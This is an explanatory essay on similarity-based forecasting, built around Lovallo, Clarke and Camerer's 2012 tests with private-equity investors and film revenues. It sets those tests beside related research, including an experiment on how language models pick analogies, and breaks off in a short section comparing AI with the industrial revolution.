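# Robust analogizing: Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer's test of forecasting from many analogies

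## How does similarity-based forecasting differ from relying on one analogy?

Forecasting by analogy means predicting how something will turn out from how similar things turned out before. A film studio does this when it expects a new thriller to earn about what its last thriller earned. Investors do it when they find a deal attractive because it resembles an earlier success, and so do people who use the industrial revolution to forecast the effects of advanced AI. Forecasters often rely on a single past case, which makes the forecast depend heavily on which case they use.

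In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) asked which analogies, and how many, lead to the best decisions. They recommended starting with a broad set of comparable past cases and giving more weight to those most like the project, film or event being forecast. They called this method similarity-based forecasting (SBF) and tested parts of it on private-equity investors and on film revenues.

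### The inside view and the outside view

In an earlier paper, *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique. They take the inside view, building a forecast from the details of the case at hand and a plan or story of how it will unfold, and they neglect the statistics of the past. The outside view is a forecast built from the recorded outcomes of similar cases.

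Their example comes from Kahneman's own experience. In 1976 he belonged to a team writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making in Israel. About a year into the work, he asked every member to write down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert in curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished some eight years later.

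The expert was on the team and had just taken part in the same exercise as everyone else. His two answers differed in the data he used. "Outside" refers to the data, so an insider can take the outside view.

Inside views tend to be too optimistic. In *The Base Rate Book*, a collection of corporate statistics for investors, Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd (2016) give the example of a merger in which the executives focus on the strengths of the combined company, even though about 60% of past deals failed to create value for the buyer.

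### Four ways to use past cases

Someone who decides to consult past cases still has to settle where the cases come from and how much each one counts. Lovallo and colleagues crossed these two choices in a matrix, which Mauboussin and colleagues reproduce. In plain words it looks like this:

| | Cases recalled from memory | Cases from an unbiased reference class |
|---|---|---|
| Every case counts the same | Single analogy | Reference class forecasting |
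| More similar cases count for more | Case-based decision theory | Similarity-based forecasting |

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable with the case being forecast. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) traces the idea to the logician John Venn, who pointed out in 1888 that a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption belongs to many groups, including all humans, all males and all consumptive patients. Each group could yield a different forecast of his remaining years. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named the idea in 1949. Similarly, Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), saw no single answer to whether a new film should be compared with the director's earlier work or with other films of its genre.

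In the single-analogy cell, an executive relies entirely on one remembered case. Mauboussin and colleagues place this close to the inside view because of how the case gets picked, even though it resembles an outside view in using a real case with a recorded outcome. *Deciding How to Decide* (2013), an article for managers by the strategy scholar Hugh Courtney with Lovallo and Clarke, warns that people naturally fix on the analogy that best supports what they already want to do. An analogy chosen that way adds a historical example to the plan without testing it.

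Case-based decision theory describes an executive who recalls a handful of cases and weights each by how comparable it seems to the new project. This improves on relying on one analogy, but the cases still come from memory. Weighting by similarity can reduce the influence of a famous hit that bears little resemblance to the project, but it can't correct for flops that nobody remembered.

Reference class forecasting deals with the memory problem by collecting cases systematically and counting each equally. Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a version of it in 1979, and *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (Theising, Wied and Ziggel, 2021) summarises its five steps. The forecaster picks the reference class, finds the distribution of its outcomes, makes an intuitive forecast of the focal case, estimates how well such forecasts usually predict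 outcomes, and moves the forecast towards the class average. As an invented example, suppose that films in a class earned 100 million dollars on average, that a studio head expects 180 million, and that the correlation between such expectations and actual revenues is 0.4. The corrected forecast is 100 + 0.4 × (180 − 100), or 132 million. If the correlation were zero, the studio head's opinion would have no effect and the forecast would be 100 million.

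Equal weighting is weak because members of a class differ in ways that matter. Mauboussin and colleagues note that acquisitions paid for in cash tend to do better than those paid for in shares, so the success rate of all acquisitions is a poor guide to a cash deal. A forecaster could drop the share deals and work with a smaller class, but SBF keeps them and gives them less weight. Compared with using a single analogy, SBF therefore changes both choices in the matrix, because the forecaster gathers cases from a broad class instead of from memory and weights each one by its resemblance to the focal case.

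### The case-based rule and the weighted forecast

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, the economists who devised the theory in the lower left cell, presented it in *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995). It is a theory of choice, and forecasting came into it later. The standard economic account has people list the possible states of the world, attach probabilities to them and choose the act with the highest expected utility. Case-based decision theory has neither states nor probabilities, as Radoc, Sugden and Turocy (2018), in *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions*, explain. A person has only a memory of past cases, each consisting of a problem *q*, the act *a* chosen in it and the result *r*. Facing a new problem *p*, the person scores each available act by

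$$U(a) = \sum_{(q,a,r) \in M} s(p,q)\,u(r)$$

Here *M* is the person's memory, *s(p,q)* is the similarity between the new problem and the remembered one, and *u(r)* is the utility of the result. The sum includes only cases in which the person chose act *a*. A result at the aspiration level has zero utility and leaves the act's score unchanged, while better results raise the score and worse ones lower it. The person picks the act with the highest score.

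An act that the person has never tried scores zero because there are no past cases of it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, found this implausible for many real decisions. For example, someone who once owned a house in a neighbourhood will draw on that experience when considering a different house there. They extended the theory to compare pairs of problem and act, so that results from similar acts count too.

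Forecasting a quantity takes one further step. If past case *i* had outcome *y<sub>i</sub>* and has similarity weight *s<sub>i</sub>*, the forecast is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i s_i\,y_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

In *Empirical Similarity*, Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2006) showed that if a person's judgments of what is more likely meet a few consistency conditions, that person forecasts as if using this formula.

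Take an invented example with four past films.

| Past film | Revenue (million dollars) | Similarity weight | Weight × revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.9 | 36 |
| B | 60 | 0.6 | 36 |
| C | 90 | 0.3 | 27 |
| D | 210 | 0.2 | 42 |
| Total | 400 | 2.0 | 141 |

A forecaster who uses only the closest film predicts 40 million for the new one. The unweighted average of the four films is 400 / 4, or 100 million, and film D accounts for more than half of it. The similarity-weighted average is 141 / 2.0, or 70.5 million. Film D still raises this forecast, but by much less.

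The 1995 rule uses the same films to score the act of making a similar one, with utility defined as revenue minus the studio's aspiration level. A studio that aspires to 60 million gets a score of +21 and should prefer the film to an untried alternative, while one that aspires to 80 million gets −19 and should not. Because the rule adds without dividing, a second copy of every film would double the first studio's score to +42 but leave the forecast at 70.5. Courtney and colleagues recommend averaging for decisions too, which removes the advantage an act gains simply from having a long record.

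According to Courtney and colleagues, the 2012 film test used an estimator of the same basic form, a similarity-weighted average of earlier films' revenues. It is distinctive in deriving its weights from ordinary moviegoers, who rated how similar each new film was to earlier ones. The researchers combined their ratings using what the article calls "simple statistical procedures". The article does not give the exact rule for turning ratings into weights, which can affect the forecast considerably. In the invented example, doubling every weight leaves the forecast unchanged, but squaring the weights, which favours close matches more strongly, lowers it from 70.5 to about 54 million.

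Ratings are one of several sources of similarity weights. Gilboa and colleagues instead estimate the weights from the data. Each case has a given list of measurable features, and a case gets less weight the further it is from the focal case on those features. The statistician estimates how much each feature should count in that distance by finding the values that would have let the formula best predict each past case from the cases before it.

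A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest outcomes that went into it, so no choice of positive weights can make the four films yield a forecast above 210 million. Gilboa and colleagues concede that the formula misses trends, and give the example of a series that has run 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, where most people would expect 6 next but the formula cannot go above 5. They recommend it for situations where past observations arose under similar circumstances.

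### More cases or closer ones

Similarity-based forecasting falls between averaging all past cases equally and using only exact matches. If every case gets the same weight, the formula gives the plain average of the whole class. If only cases identical to the focal case get any weight, it gives the average of those few, and often there are none. Gilboa and colleagues justify the intermediate approach on the grounds that data are scarce, since a forecaster with thousands of exact matches would have no reason to use other cases.

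How far to move from one analogy toward a broad class of cases depends on two sources of error. Every past outcome is partly due to luck, such as a rival release or a scandal involving the star, and luck tends to cancel out over many cases. Past cases also differ systematically from the one being forecast, and those differences may not cancel out. If films in a broad class had bigger budgets than the new one, for example, adding more of them makes the forecast steadier but leaves it too high.

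A second invented calculation puts numbers on this. Suppose that films A to D differ from the new film in ways that push their expected revenues above its own by 0, 10, 30 and 80 million dollars, and that luck then moves each film's revenue independently. For normalised weights *w<sub>i</sub>* (each weight divided by the total), systematic differences *b<sub>i</sub>* and a standard deviation of luck *σ*, the mean squared error in estimating the new film's expected revenue is

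$$\Big(\sum_i w_i b_i\Big)^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2$$

The typical errors, meaning the square roots of this quantity, come out as follows in millions of dollars:

| Standard deviation of luck | Closest film alone | Equal average | Similarity-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 17 |
| 50 | 50 | 39 | 32 |
| 150 | 150 | 81 | 87 |

In this example, the single analogy is best when luck is small, below about 19 million. The weighted average is best between there and about 94 million, and the equal average is best above that. The calculation favors the single analogy by assuming that the forecaster has correctly identified the closest film and that this film does not differ systematically from the new one. It also favors the averages, because it treats luck as independent across films. If four films are released during the same recession, they share the bad luck, and averaging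 them removes little of it.

Mauboussin and colleagues likewise suggest, as a rule of thumb, giving more weight to the record of the whole class the more an outcome depends on luck. Theising requires at least 20 cases before treating a set of firms as a reference class, a working minimum for describing a whole distribution of outcomes. The four films would fall short of that minimum, as would nearly every analogy that an executive could recall in a meeting.

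A large class can still be biased. If the forecaster selects similar cases by judgment, those that come easily to mind are again likely to be overrepresented, and the method moves back towards the left-hand column of the matrix. Theising and colleagues object that the 2012 paper's comparison cases were chosen subjectively. Their alternative selects past firms by a measured characteristic, such as an operating margin within one percentage point of the focal firm's, and counts each selected firm equally. This keeps memory from influencing the selection, but it also creates a sharp cutoff that excludes firms just outside the margin while giving full weight to those just inside it.

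## What did the two tests do, and what did they find?

In the private-equity test, Lovallo and colleagues compared investors' forecasts for a current deal with the returns on their earlier deals. In the film test, they used SBF itself to predict box-office revenue. In their abstract, they conclude from the first test that forming a reference class "performs better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker", and from the second that SBF forecasts film revenue more accurately than regression models do. The film result is better supported. But neither the abstract nor any later account of the tests describes a comparison between many analogies and the single closest one.

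### Private-equity investors and their own deals

Private-equity firms buy companies, try to make them more valuable and sell them some years later, so investors have to forecast a deal's return long before they learn it. As Mauboussin and colleagues describe the test, each investor first set out the key steps to success, the performance milestones and the expected rate of return for a current deal. This produced the inside view. The investor then recalled two similar past deals, compared their quality with that of the current one and wrote down their returns. Investors could then revise their original forecast.

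The average forecast for the current deal was almost 30 per cent, compared with close to 20 per cent for the past deals. No investor expected the current deal to do worse than the comparable ones. Of those who expected it to do better, over 80 per cent lowered their forecast when they had the chance.

The gap between the forecasts and the past returns is more likely to come from what each one measures than from better current deals. A forecast built from steps and milestones comes close to what a deal will earn if those steps succeed, while the return on a finished deal includes the effects of whatever went wrong. The current deals may have been better, but the past deals had presumably also looked attractive when investors chose them. If current deals were sometimes better and sometimes worse than earlier ones, at least a few investors should have forecast a lower return than their own past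 deals had earned. A better test would have compared the investors' original forecasts for the two past deals with what those deals went on to earn.

Neither the abstract nor the later accounts mention the returns that the current deals eventually made. The test therefore shows a gap and a correction, but not whether the correction made the forecasts more accurate. Suppose an investor lowers a forecast from 30 to 25 per cent (an invented figure, since Mauboussin and colleagues do not give the size of the revisions). The new forecast is closer to the truth only if the deal returns less than 27.5 per cent. Inside views are often too optimistic, so the revision probably helped, but that judgment draws on other research.

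The revisions are also hard to interpret. Asking investors for a forecast, then for two less flattering comparisons, and then whether they want to revise the forecast gives them a fairly strong hint. Some might have lowered their numbers simply because they were asked to reconsider. A control group that could revise without recalling past deals would have separated the effect of the comparisons from the effect of being asked, but the accounts do not mention one. They also omit the number of investors and the share whose two figures were equal, so the size of the group behind the 80 per cent is unknown.

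### Are two recalled deals a reference class?

Two deals from an investor's memory fail two requirements that Lovallo later set out for a reference class. In *Behavioral strategy in the wild*, Borchardt, Kamzabek and Lovallo (2022) advise forecasters to collect enough cases for the class to be statistically valid, and to include past projects whether or not they succeeded, so that planners do not fix on successes that are recent and easy to recall. In the matrix, the two deals belong in the left-hand column with the other methods that rely on recall.

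With so few similar deals, the comparison is unreliable for any one investor. If returns on similar deals vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (again an invented figure), the average of two independent deals has a standard deviation of about 14 points, larger than the 10-point gap in the test. With twenty deals it would be about 4.5 points. Averaging over many investors removes much of this noise, so the overall gap could be reliable even though each investor's similar deals were a poor guide to the deal in question.

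Theising and colleagues object to the study's subjective choice of cases because averaging does not remove a bias towards deals that come easily to mind. (They mistakenly describe the study as forecasting stock returns.) If investors remember their successes best, the true average for similar deals is below 20 per cent, and the test understates how optimistic they were. The bias therefore does little to weaken the finding that investors expected too much relative to their record, but it gives more reason to doubt that 20 per cent is the figure they should have moved towards.

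As Mauboussin and colleagues describe it, the test also can't support the abstract's claim that a larger, systematically collected reference class does better than a few familiar deals. The investors start with no explicit analogies and then consider two familiar ones. That could show that two analogies change a forecast, but the investors never use a larger class.

### Other accounts of the private-equity result

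*Bias Busters*, a McKinsey Quarterly article from a series Lovallo wrote with Tim Koller, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, describes a different exercise. A group at a private-equity company built a forecast for an ongoing investment from the bottom up, and its median expected return was about 50 per cent. The group then filled in a table comparing the investment with categories of similar investments, including the average return in each category. Its forecast was more than double the return on the most similar investments.

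The article does not identify the group or link it to the 2012 paper. The 50 and 30 per cent figures alone would not prove that there were two groups, because a median and an average can differ widely within one sample. But the tasks also differ, since participants were asked to recall two deals in one and to give average returns by category in the other. The safest reading is that these are separate exercises, and their numbers should not be combined. Working with categories is closer to forming a reference class than recalling two deals is. The article also says that private-equity teams "built a more accurate forecast using the outside view", but it reports no realised return for this investment either.

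*Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, an article on the finance-education site Simple Model, retells the account in David Epstein's book *Range*. According to the article, investors forecast returns on their own deals that were 50 per cent higher than those on similar outside deals. This is a relative difference, and it fits the figures from Mauboussin and colleagues, because 30 is 50 per cent more than 20. It is unrelated to the median return of 50 per cent in the McKinsey exercise.

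| Account | What investors compared the current deal with | Forecast for the current deal | Return on the comparison deals | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mauboussin and colleagues | Two past deals from memory | Almost 30% on average | Close to 20% on average | Over 80% of those with a higher forecast lowered it |
| A Simple Model | Similar outside deals | 50% above the comparison deals | No figure | Investors lowered their forecasts sharply |
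| McKinsey Quarterly | Categories of similar investments | Median of about 50% | Less than half the forecast | No figure |

According to A Simple Model, Lovallo had expected the opposite result, that investors would estimate returns more accurately on deals they had researched exhaustively. The article concludes that more detail about a deal produces more optimism. That is plausible, but the test could not isolate the effect of detail. Investors knew more about their own current deals and had more at stake in them, and either could have raised their forecasts. Separating the two would require giving different investors different amounts of detail about the same deal.

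### Nineteen films and a crowd of moviegoers

Film revenues make a better test of accuracy because the outcome is public soon after release. The forecasts also matter commercially, since Courtney and colleagues put the average production cost of films opening in at least 600 theatres at 70 million dollars, and only three or four films in ten break even or make a profit. Studio executives usually choose which films to make by intuition, supplemented by regression. A regression estimates from past films how revenue varies with measurable features such as budget and genre, then applies the resulting formula to the new film.

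Courtney and colleagues describe a study in which two of them used SBF to forecast revenues for 19 wide-release films. They do not name the 2012 paper, but the method, subject and two authors match it. The moviegoers rated the films' similarity in online surveys after reading a brief summary of each film's plot, stars and other main features.

In McKinsey's podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo recalled that participants needed only a poster and a one- or two-line description from the review site Metacritic, and that each received a free cinema ticket. They compared the film being forecast with a reference class of 40 others, selected by the researchers for genre, actors and story line. If each of the 19 films had its own class of 40, the survey covered 760 pairs. Neither account gives the number of raters or the scale on which they scored similarity.

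Courtney and colleagues report that the SBF forecasts were on average "twice as accurate" as those from expert opinion and standard regression, and were particularly good at identifying films that would earn little. A weighted average pulls every forecast towards the middle of its class, which should make such films hard to identify. SBF could have identified them only if the classes differed in their typical revenue or the raters gave a lot of weight to earlier films that also earned little.

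The similarity ratings may also have reflected how appealing the raters found each film. A moviegoer who thinks a film looks cheap or dull might rate it as similar to other cheap or dull films, many of which flopped. The similarity score would then include a forecast of the film's appeal, made by the kind of person who buys the tickets. This would be a good way to predict revenue, but part of the method's success would come from the raters' knowledge of their own tastes, an advantage they lack when comparing, say, chemical plants.

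Nineteen films is a small sample, and one or two surprise hits could change the average error considerably. All 19 reached wide release, so the sample leaves out projects that studios considered and dropped. Raters saw a poster and a summary of plot and stars. A studio can have the summary when it decides whether to make a film, but the poster usually comes later, after the studio has spent most of the money. If the accuracy depended on the poster, the result would apply more to marketing and distribution decisions than to decisions about which films to make.

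### Did similarity ratings replace the regression or join it?

The two accounts conflict on whether the similarity ratings were used in place of a regression or as an input to one. Courtney and colleagues present SBF as a weighted average that outperformed regression, and the abstract likewise compares SBF with regression models. In the podcast, however, Lovallo said that the average error was 25 per cent "when we added similarity ratings to the typical regression things", such as budget and whether the film was an action movie.

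Both could be true if the researchers ran a pure SBF forecast and a combined model. Lovallo's advice elsewhere in the podcast points to a combined model, since he suggests using features like genre to form the reference class and putting budget, which varies continuously, straight into the regression. Until we know which model produced the 25 per cent error, we shouldn't treat it as the result for SBF alone.

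The distinction affects how impressive the figure is, because adding even a useless variable to an ordinary regression can never worsen its fit to the films used to estimate it. With 19 films, five variables unrelated to revenue would still appear, on average, to explain about 28 per cent of the variation (5 divided by 18). A fair comparison requires out-of-sample forecasts, which are forecasts for films that weren't used to estimate the formula.

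Lovallo's remarks leave this open. He called the 25 per cent a "residual error", a term statisticians normally use for the errors left over after fitting a model to data. Yet he also spoke of having made the forecasts "beforehand", which implies that they came before the films' release. A pure SBF forecast would raise less concern, because a weighted average of earlier films' revenues does not use the new film's revenue, unless the researchers tuned the rule for turning ratings into weights after seeing the results. They could also have tuned the choice of the 40 films. Lovallo advises companies to agree on their reference cases before they see the answer, because otherwise people can adjust the cases to suit the forecast they want.

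### Was the closest film tested alone?

None of these accounts reports how well the single most similar film would have predicted revenue, so the film test does not show that many analogies beat one. Comparing SBF with regression can't show this, because regression also draws on the records of many past films. SBF's better performance supports one way of using those records over another. It also suggests, usefully, that ordinary people's sense of resemblance captures something that budget and genre miss.

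The missing comparison would have been easy to make. Once raters had scored 40 earlier films, the researchers could have used the revenue of the highest-scoring film as a forecast and measured its error. They could also have used the plain average of all 40, to show how much weighting by similarity adds to a forecast from a broad class. Film revenues depend heavily on luck, so there is good reason to expect the single-film forecast to do badly. That expectation comes from the statistics of averaging, and these accounts of the test include no result that confirms it.

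The closest thing to evidence about single analogies is an anecdote Lovallo told in the McKinsey podcast. He met the head of a film studio and asked how far off the studio's forecasts usually were. The man answered, "One hundred percent." When Lovallo asked how many analogies the studio used, the man said it sometimes used one, and that the most he had ever used was two.

Lovallo offered to cut the error by 75 per cent, from 100 per cent to 25 per cent. The studio head's example doesn't support so large a gain. In it, he expected 100 million dollars from a film that then made 50 million or 150 million. Either miss is 50 per cent of the forecast, but as a share of actual revenue the misses are 100 per cent and 33 per cent. If his typical miss was half the forecast and Lovallo's 25 per cent used the same measure, the method would have halved the error, which is consistent with the phrase "twice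 as accurate" used by Courtney and colleagues. McKinsey Quarterly cites a 70 per cent reduction in error from using the correct reference class, but doesn't state what the forecasters had used before.

Even halving the forecast error would be worth a lot to a studio, so Lovallo offered to forecast one studio's next slate of films and be paid only if the forecasts helped. By Lovallo's account, the studio head believed him but declined. The studio head chose twelve films a year, would be in the job for only a few years, and did not want evidence that he should have chosen differently.

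## Do other studies find that several analogies beat one?

Later evidence mostly favours using many cases. The best evidence comes from forecasts of company earnings, which became more accurate as the number of similar cases behind each forecast rose to about 90. Studies of people forecasting from their own analogies are smaller and harder to interpret.

### Experts who list their own analogies

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) proposed a procedure for making better use of the analogies that experts already draw. Each expert lists past cases that resemble the one being forecast, rates how similar each is, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the current case. An administrator then derives a forecast from these answers.

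They tried the procedure on eight conflicts, asking experts to predict what the parties would decide. Experts relying on unaided judgment were right 32 per cent of the time, which was little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time, rising to 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

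Nobody assigned the experts to use one analogy or two, so that last figure doesn't establish that two beat one. Someone who can name two comparable conflicts, and who has direct experience of one of them, probably knows more about conflicts in general and might have forecast better by any method. The group may also have had easier conflicts to forecast, because a dispute that resembles many others is easier to find analogies for and may be easier to predict for the same reason. And since experts had to meet both conditions to be in the group, the figure can't separate the effect of a second analogy from the effect of direct experience.

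A fairer test would take experts who had each listed several analogies and derive two forecasts from each list, one from the closest analogy and one from all of them. If an administrator adopts the outcome of the highest-rated analogy, the forecast is based on one case, however many the expert listed.

The rise from 32 to 46 per cent is better evidence, but it supports using analogies in a structured way rather than using more of them. The unaided experts may well have been thinking of analogies too, but less carefully.

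Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, tested a simplified version in early 2018. They gave business students a disguised description of a past European space mission to another planet and asked how fully it would achieve its five scientific aims. The students chose among five bands, so a random guess had a 20 per cent chance of being right.

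| Method | Time allowed | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgment | 5 minutes | 22.6% of 53 students |
| Recalling and rating analogies alone | 15 minutes | 27.3% of about 45 students |
| Pooling analogies in groups of six or seven | 2 hours | 57.1% of the groups |

About 12 students were correct in each of the first two rows, so recalling analogies alone made almost no difference. Many students thought of only one or two analogies, and some thought of none. The groups did much better, but 57.1 per cent is four groups out of seven (the paper mentions eight). If each group had a 27 per cent chance of being right, four or more of the seven would still succeed about 9 per cent of the time.

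The groups also had far more time, and most of their members had already worked on the question. No group discussed the mission without using analogies, so the gain could have come from the discussion alone. Green and Armstrong, however, found that collaboration did not help.

### Similar firms and calibrated forecasts

Experts in both of these studies chose their own cases, so Theising and colleagues make the same objection to structured analogies as to the 2012 tests. Their own method selects past firms that were similar to the firm being forecast on one measured trait, and uses the sales growth those firms went on to achieve as a distribution of possible outcomes.

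They compared 27 traits using data on 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019, and each forecast used only outcomes that were already known at the time. The test was one of calibration, meaning whether outcomes occur as often as the forecasts imply. For each firm, they calculated the share of its neighbours that had grown no faster than the firm itself then did:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of neighbours with growth} \le \text{the firm's actual growth}}{\text{number of neighbours}}$$

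If the reference classes are well chosen, the values of *p* should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A tenth of firms should land in the bottom tenth of their class, and half below its median. If the classes are too optimistic, too many firms land near the bottom.

For growth one year ahead, the best trait was the change in a firm's operating margin (its operating profit as a share of sales) over the previous six years. The results differed from an even spread by an average of only 0.17 percentage points across nine percentiles from the 1st to the 99th. Theising and colleagues suggest that margins did well because they reflect both competition in an industry and a firm's position within it, which also affect how fast the firm will grow. Firms whose margins had risen further generally grew faster afterwards.

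A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative, though. Suppose a forecaster ignores every trait and gives each firm the growth distribution of all firms. As long as that distribution stays stable over time, the forecaster will pass the test, because a tenth of firms will always fall in its bottom tenth. Yet nobody could use these forecasts to tell which firms will grow. So although the test can detect biased classes, it can miss unbiased ones that are too broad.

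It therefore can't show how many cases to use. Theising and colleagues found that class size made little difference, but a small class of close neighbours and a large class of distant ones could both be well calibrated while differing greatly in accuracy. Their method also leaves out firms that disappeared before the forecast date. Only about 48 per cent of firms were still in the data after ten years, so the long-range forecasts describe the growth of survivors.

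### Ninety neighbours and the earnings forecasts

Research on company earnings measures the size of forecast errors directly. Easton, Kapons and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbor Matching*, matched firms by their recent earnings histories. They divided each firm's earnings by its stock-market value, which makes large and small firms comparable, and put the results on a standard scale. The distance between focal firm *i* in year *t* and another firm *j* in an earlier year *s* is then

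$$d = \sqrt{(x_{i,t}-x_{j,s})^2 + (x_{i,t-1}-x_{j,s-1})^2}$$

where *x* is the standardised figure. The method searches the previous ten years for the 80 closest matches and finds what each of them earned in the following year, again relative to market value. The median of those 80 figures, multiplied by the focal firm's market value, is the forecast.

In one illustration, they forecast IBM's 2012 earnings using five years of history and only ten neighbours. The matches included Irwin Financial in 2001 and Envision Healthcare in 2010, which an analyst valuing IBM would be unlikely to think of. Individually, the ten neighbours implied earnings from 11.2 to 19.8 billion dollars, with a median of 14.5 billion. All ten had histories close to IBM's, so a forecaster who relied on just one could have ended up anywhere in that range.

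The main benchmark was a regression by Hou, van Dijk and Zhang that predicts earnings from a firm's current earnings, assets, dividends and accruals (the part of earnings that comes from accounting adjustments rather than cash). In data from 1978 to 2018, the neighbour forecasts for one year ahead had an average error about 27 per cent smaller than the regression's. Forecasts from similar cases also beat a regression in the film test.

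In a later draft, *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021), Easton, Kapons and colleagues used data up to 1995 to choose the number of neighbours, or similar cases. They tried between 10 and 200. Errors fell by less and less as the number grew, and the best choice was 90. They then tested the method on 62,710 forecasts for 1998 to 2018, a separate period, to avoid tuning it to the results it had to predict.

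The similarity of the firms mattered as well as their number. The average error was 6.8 per cent of a firm's market value with the 90 closest neighbours, but more than 10 per cent when the forecast came from all firms. Picking firms at random did no better, however many the researchers picked. So a forecaster gains from using many cases, provided they resemble the one being forecast, which is close to what Lovallo and colleagues recommend.

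Even Easton and colleagues did not test the single closest case, since the smallest number of neighbours they tried was ten. One neighbour would very likely have done worse, because forecasts improved between 10 and 90 neighbours and a single firm's earnings in a single year depend heavily on luck. But it would be wrong to apply the number 90 to other subjects. Easton and colleagues could choose from tens of thousands of records, so their ninetieth match was still close. A studio with 40 comparable films, or a historian with five comparable revolutions, runs out of close matches much sooner.

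The forecast was also usually less accurate when the middle half of the neighbours' earnings covered a wide range. Forecasters can therefore use the spread to judge when to distrust a forecast, which they can't do with a single analogy.

Matching firms on more traits, such as assets and dividends, however, generally left the error about the same or made it larger, because a firm that matches on five traits usually matches less closely on each of them. In the published version, *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (2024), the method forecast earnings per share more accurately than professional analysts two and three years ahead, but less accurately one year ahead. Perhaps analysts know things about the coming year that past earnings do not yet reflect.

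### What the company studies leave out

Like SBF, both lines of company research start from a broad set of recorded cases and select the similar ones, but they give each selected case equal weight. Theising and colleagues mention that a forecaster could weight the cases in their reference classes by similarity, but they did not test this.

The company studies also leave out human similarity ratings, the most distinctive part of the film test. If anything, their results give some reason to doubt such ratings. Most people asked to find firms similar to IBM would probably start with other technology companies. Yet Theising and colleagues got their worst results at one, three and five years from classes based on industry. In the study by Easton and colleagues, on average only 16 per cent of the neighbours used came from the focal firm's own industry. Such ratings may work better for films, because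 the people rating them were also the customers.

None of these studies had investors revise a forecast after recalling past deals or used moviegoers' ratings to predict revenue, so none directly replicates either 2012 test. The evidence that human ratings improve a forecast from many cases therefore still comes from 19 films.

### Can language models find the cases?

Collecting cases by hand is slow, so forecasters might want to give the job to a large language model. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions*, published in *Strategy Science*, reports an experiment that compared how well people and models chose between analogies. It tested 199 students at a business school in France and eight models, which completed 512 trials in total.

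Participants first read two stories. In one, a doctor treats a tumour by splitting a strong beam of radiation into weaker ones that converge on it. The other, about dolphins, illustrated survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain after others have dropped out. Each participant then tried to solve a business problem, either about supplying a factory or about a staff training programme. The radiation story suggested the solution to the factory problem, and the dolphin story suggested the solution to the training problem. Some participants were also given a hint that one of the stories could help.

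The researchers measured recall, the share of valid analogies that participants used, and precision, the share of the analogies used that were valid. In one group, 107 students each had one valid analogy available and no hint. Only 16 used it and 4 used the wrong story, so recall was 15 per cent and precision was 80 per cent. With a hint, recall was still only 20 to 40 per cent, and precision was 70 to 75 per cent.

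The models had almost the opposite pattern. Given a hint, they found nearly all the valid analogies but often added spurious ones. Without it, all but one had recall near zero. Their high recall with the hint is less impressive than it sounds, because each story was valid in half of the trials. A model that reported using both stories every time would have 100 per cent recall and 50 per cent precision. The hint may have encouraged something like this, since models tend to treat a suggestion as an instruction.

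Some of the spurious analogies were quite persuasive. Several models reasoned from the divided radiation beam that each department needs its own training programme, which is coherent advice but doesn't address the survivorship bias in the evidence for the programme. Models that reason step by step before answering made fewer false matches when they had a hint, and they solved more problems than the students. But when they went wrong, they were more likely to invent a plausible causal link than to be misled by a superficial resemblance.

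The models, which include GPT-4, Mistral 7B, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, date from 2023 to 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The students were beginners in strategy. The researchers also supplied both stories, so the experiment did not test whether a model can find relevant cases on its own.

Still, the results suggest that a sensible way to build a reference class is to explicitly ask a model for a long list of candidates, then have people or a fixed rule check each one before anybody looks at the outcomes. A false match that gets through does less harm in a large class than it would as the only analogy. In a class of 20 equally weighted cases, one false match contributes 5 per cent of the forecast, and giving it a low similarity weight would reduce that further.

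The harm adds up if the errors all point the same way. A model trained on far more text about famous successes than about forgotten failures might well suggest too many successes, much as executives do from memory. Asking it for more cases would not correct that. If a complete record exists, such as a database of every film released in a decade, it is safer to take the cases from it and use the model only to help judge which ones are similar.

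## What does the result mean for comparing AI with the industrial revolution?

Lovallo and colleagues did not test their method on economic transformations, so their results are not direct evidence about how to forecast the effects of AI. The statistical case for averaging over many past outcomes applies to any subject where luck matters. But averaging helps much less here, because there have been only a few comparable transformations and each grew partly out of the ones before.

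### The industrial revolution and its rivals

Researchers use the comparison to define transformative AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, quote a 2016 definition: AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. They rank the industrial revolution above electricity because it began the self-sustaining growth that continues today, and because trends in health, incomes and energy use all changed at around the same time.

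Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that artificial general intelligence would have ten times the impact of the industrial revolution at ten times the speed, with a century of change in a decade. By artificial general intelligence he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 reported the remark in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

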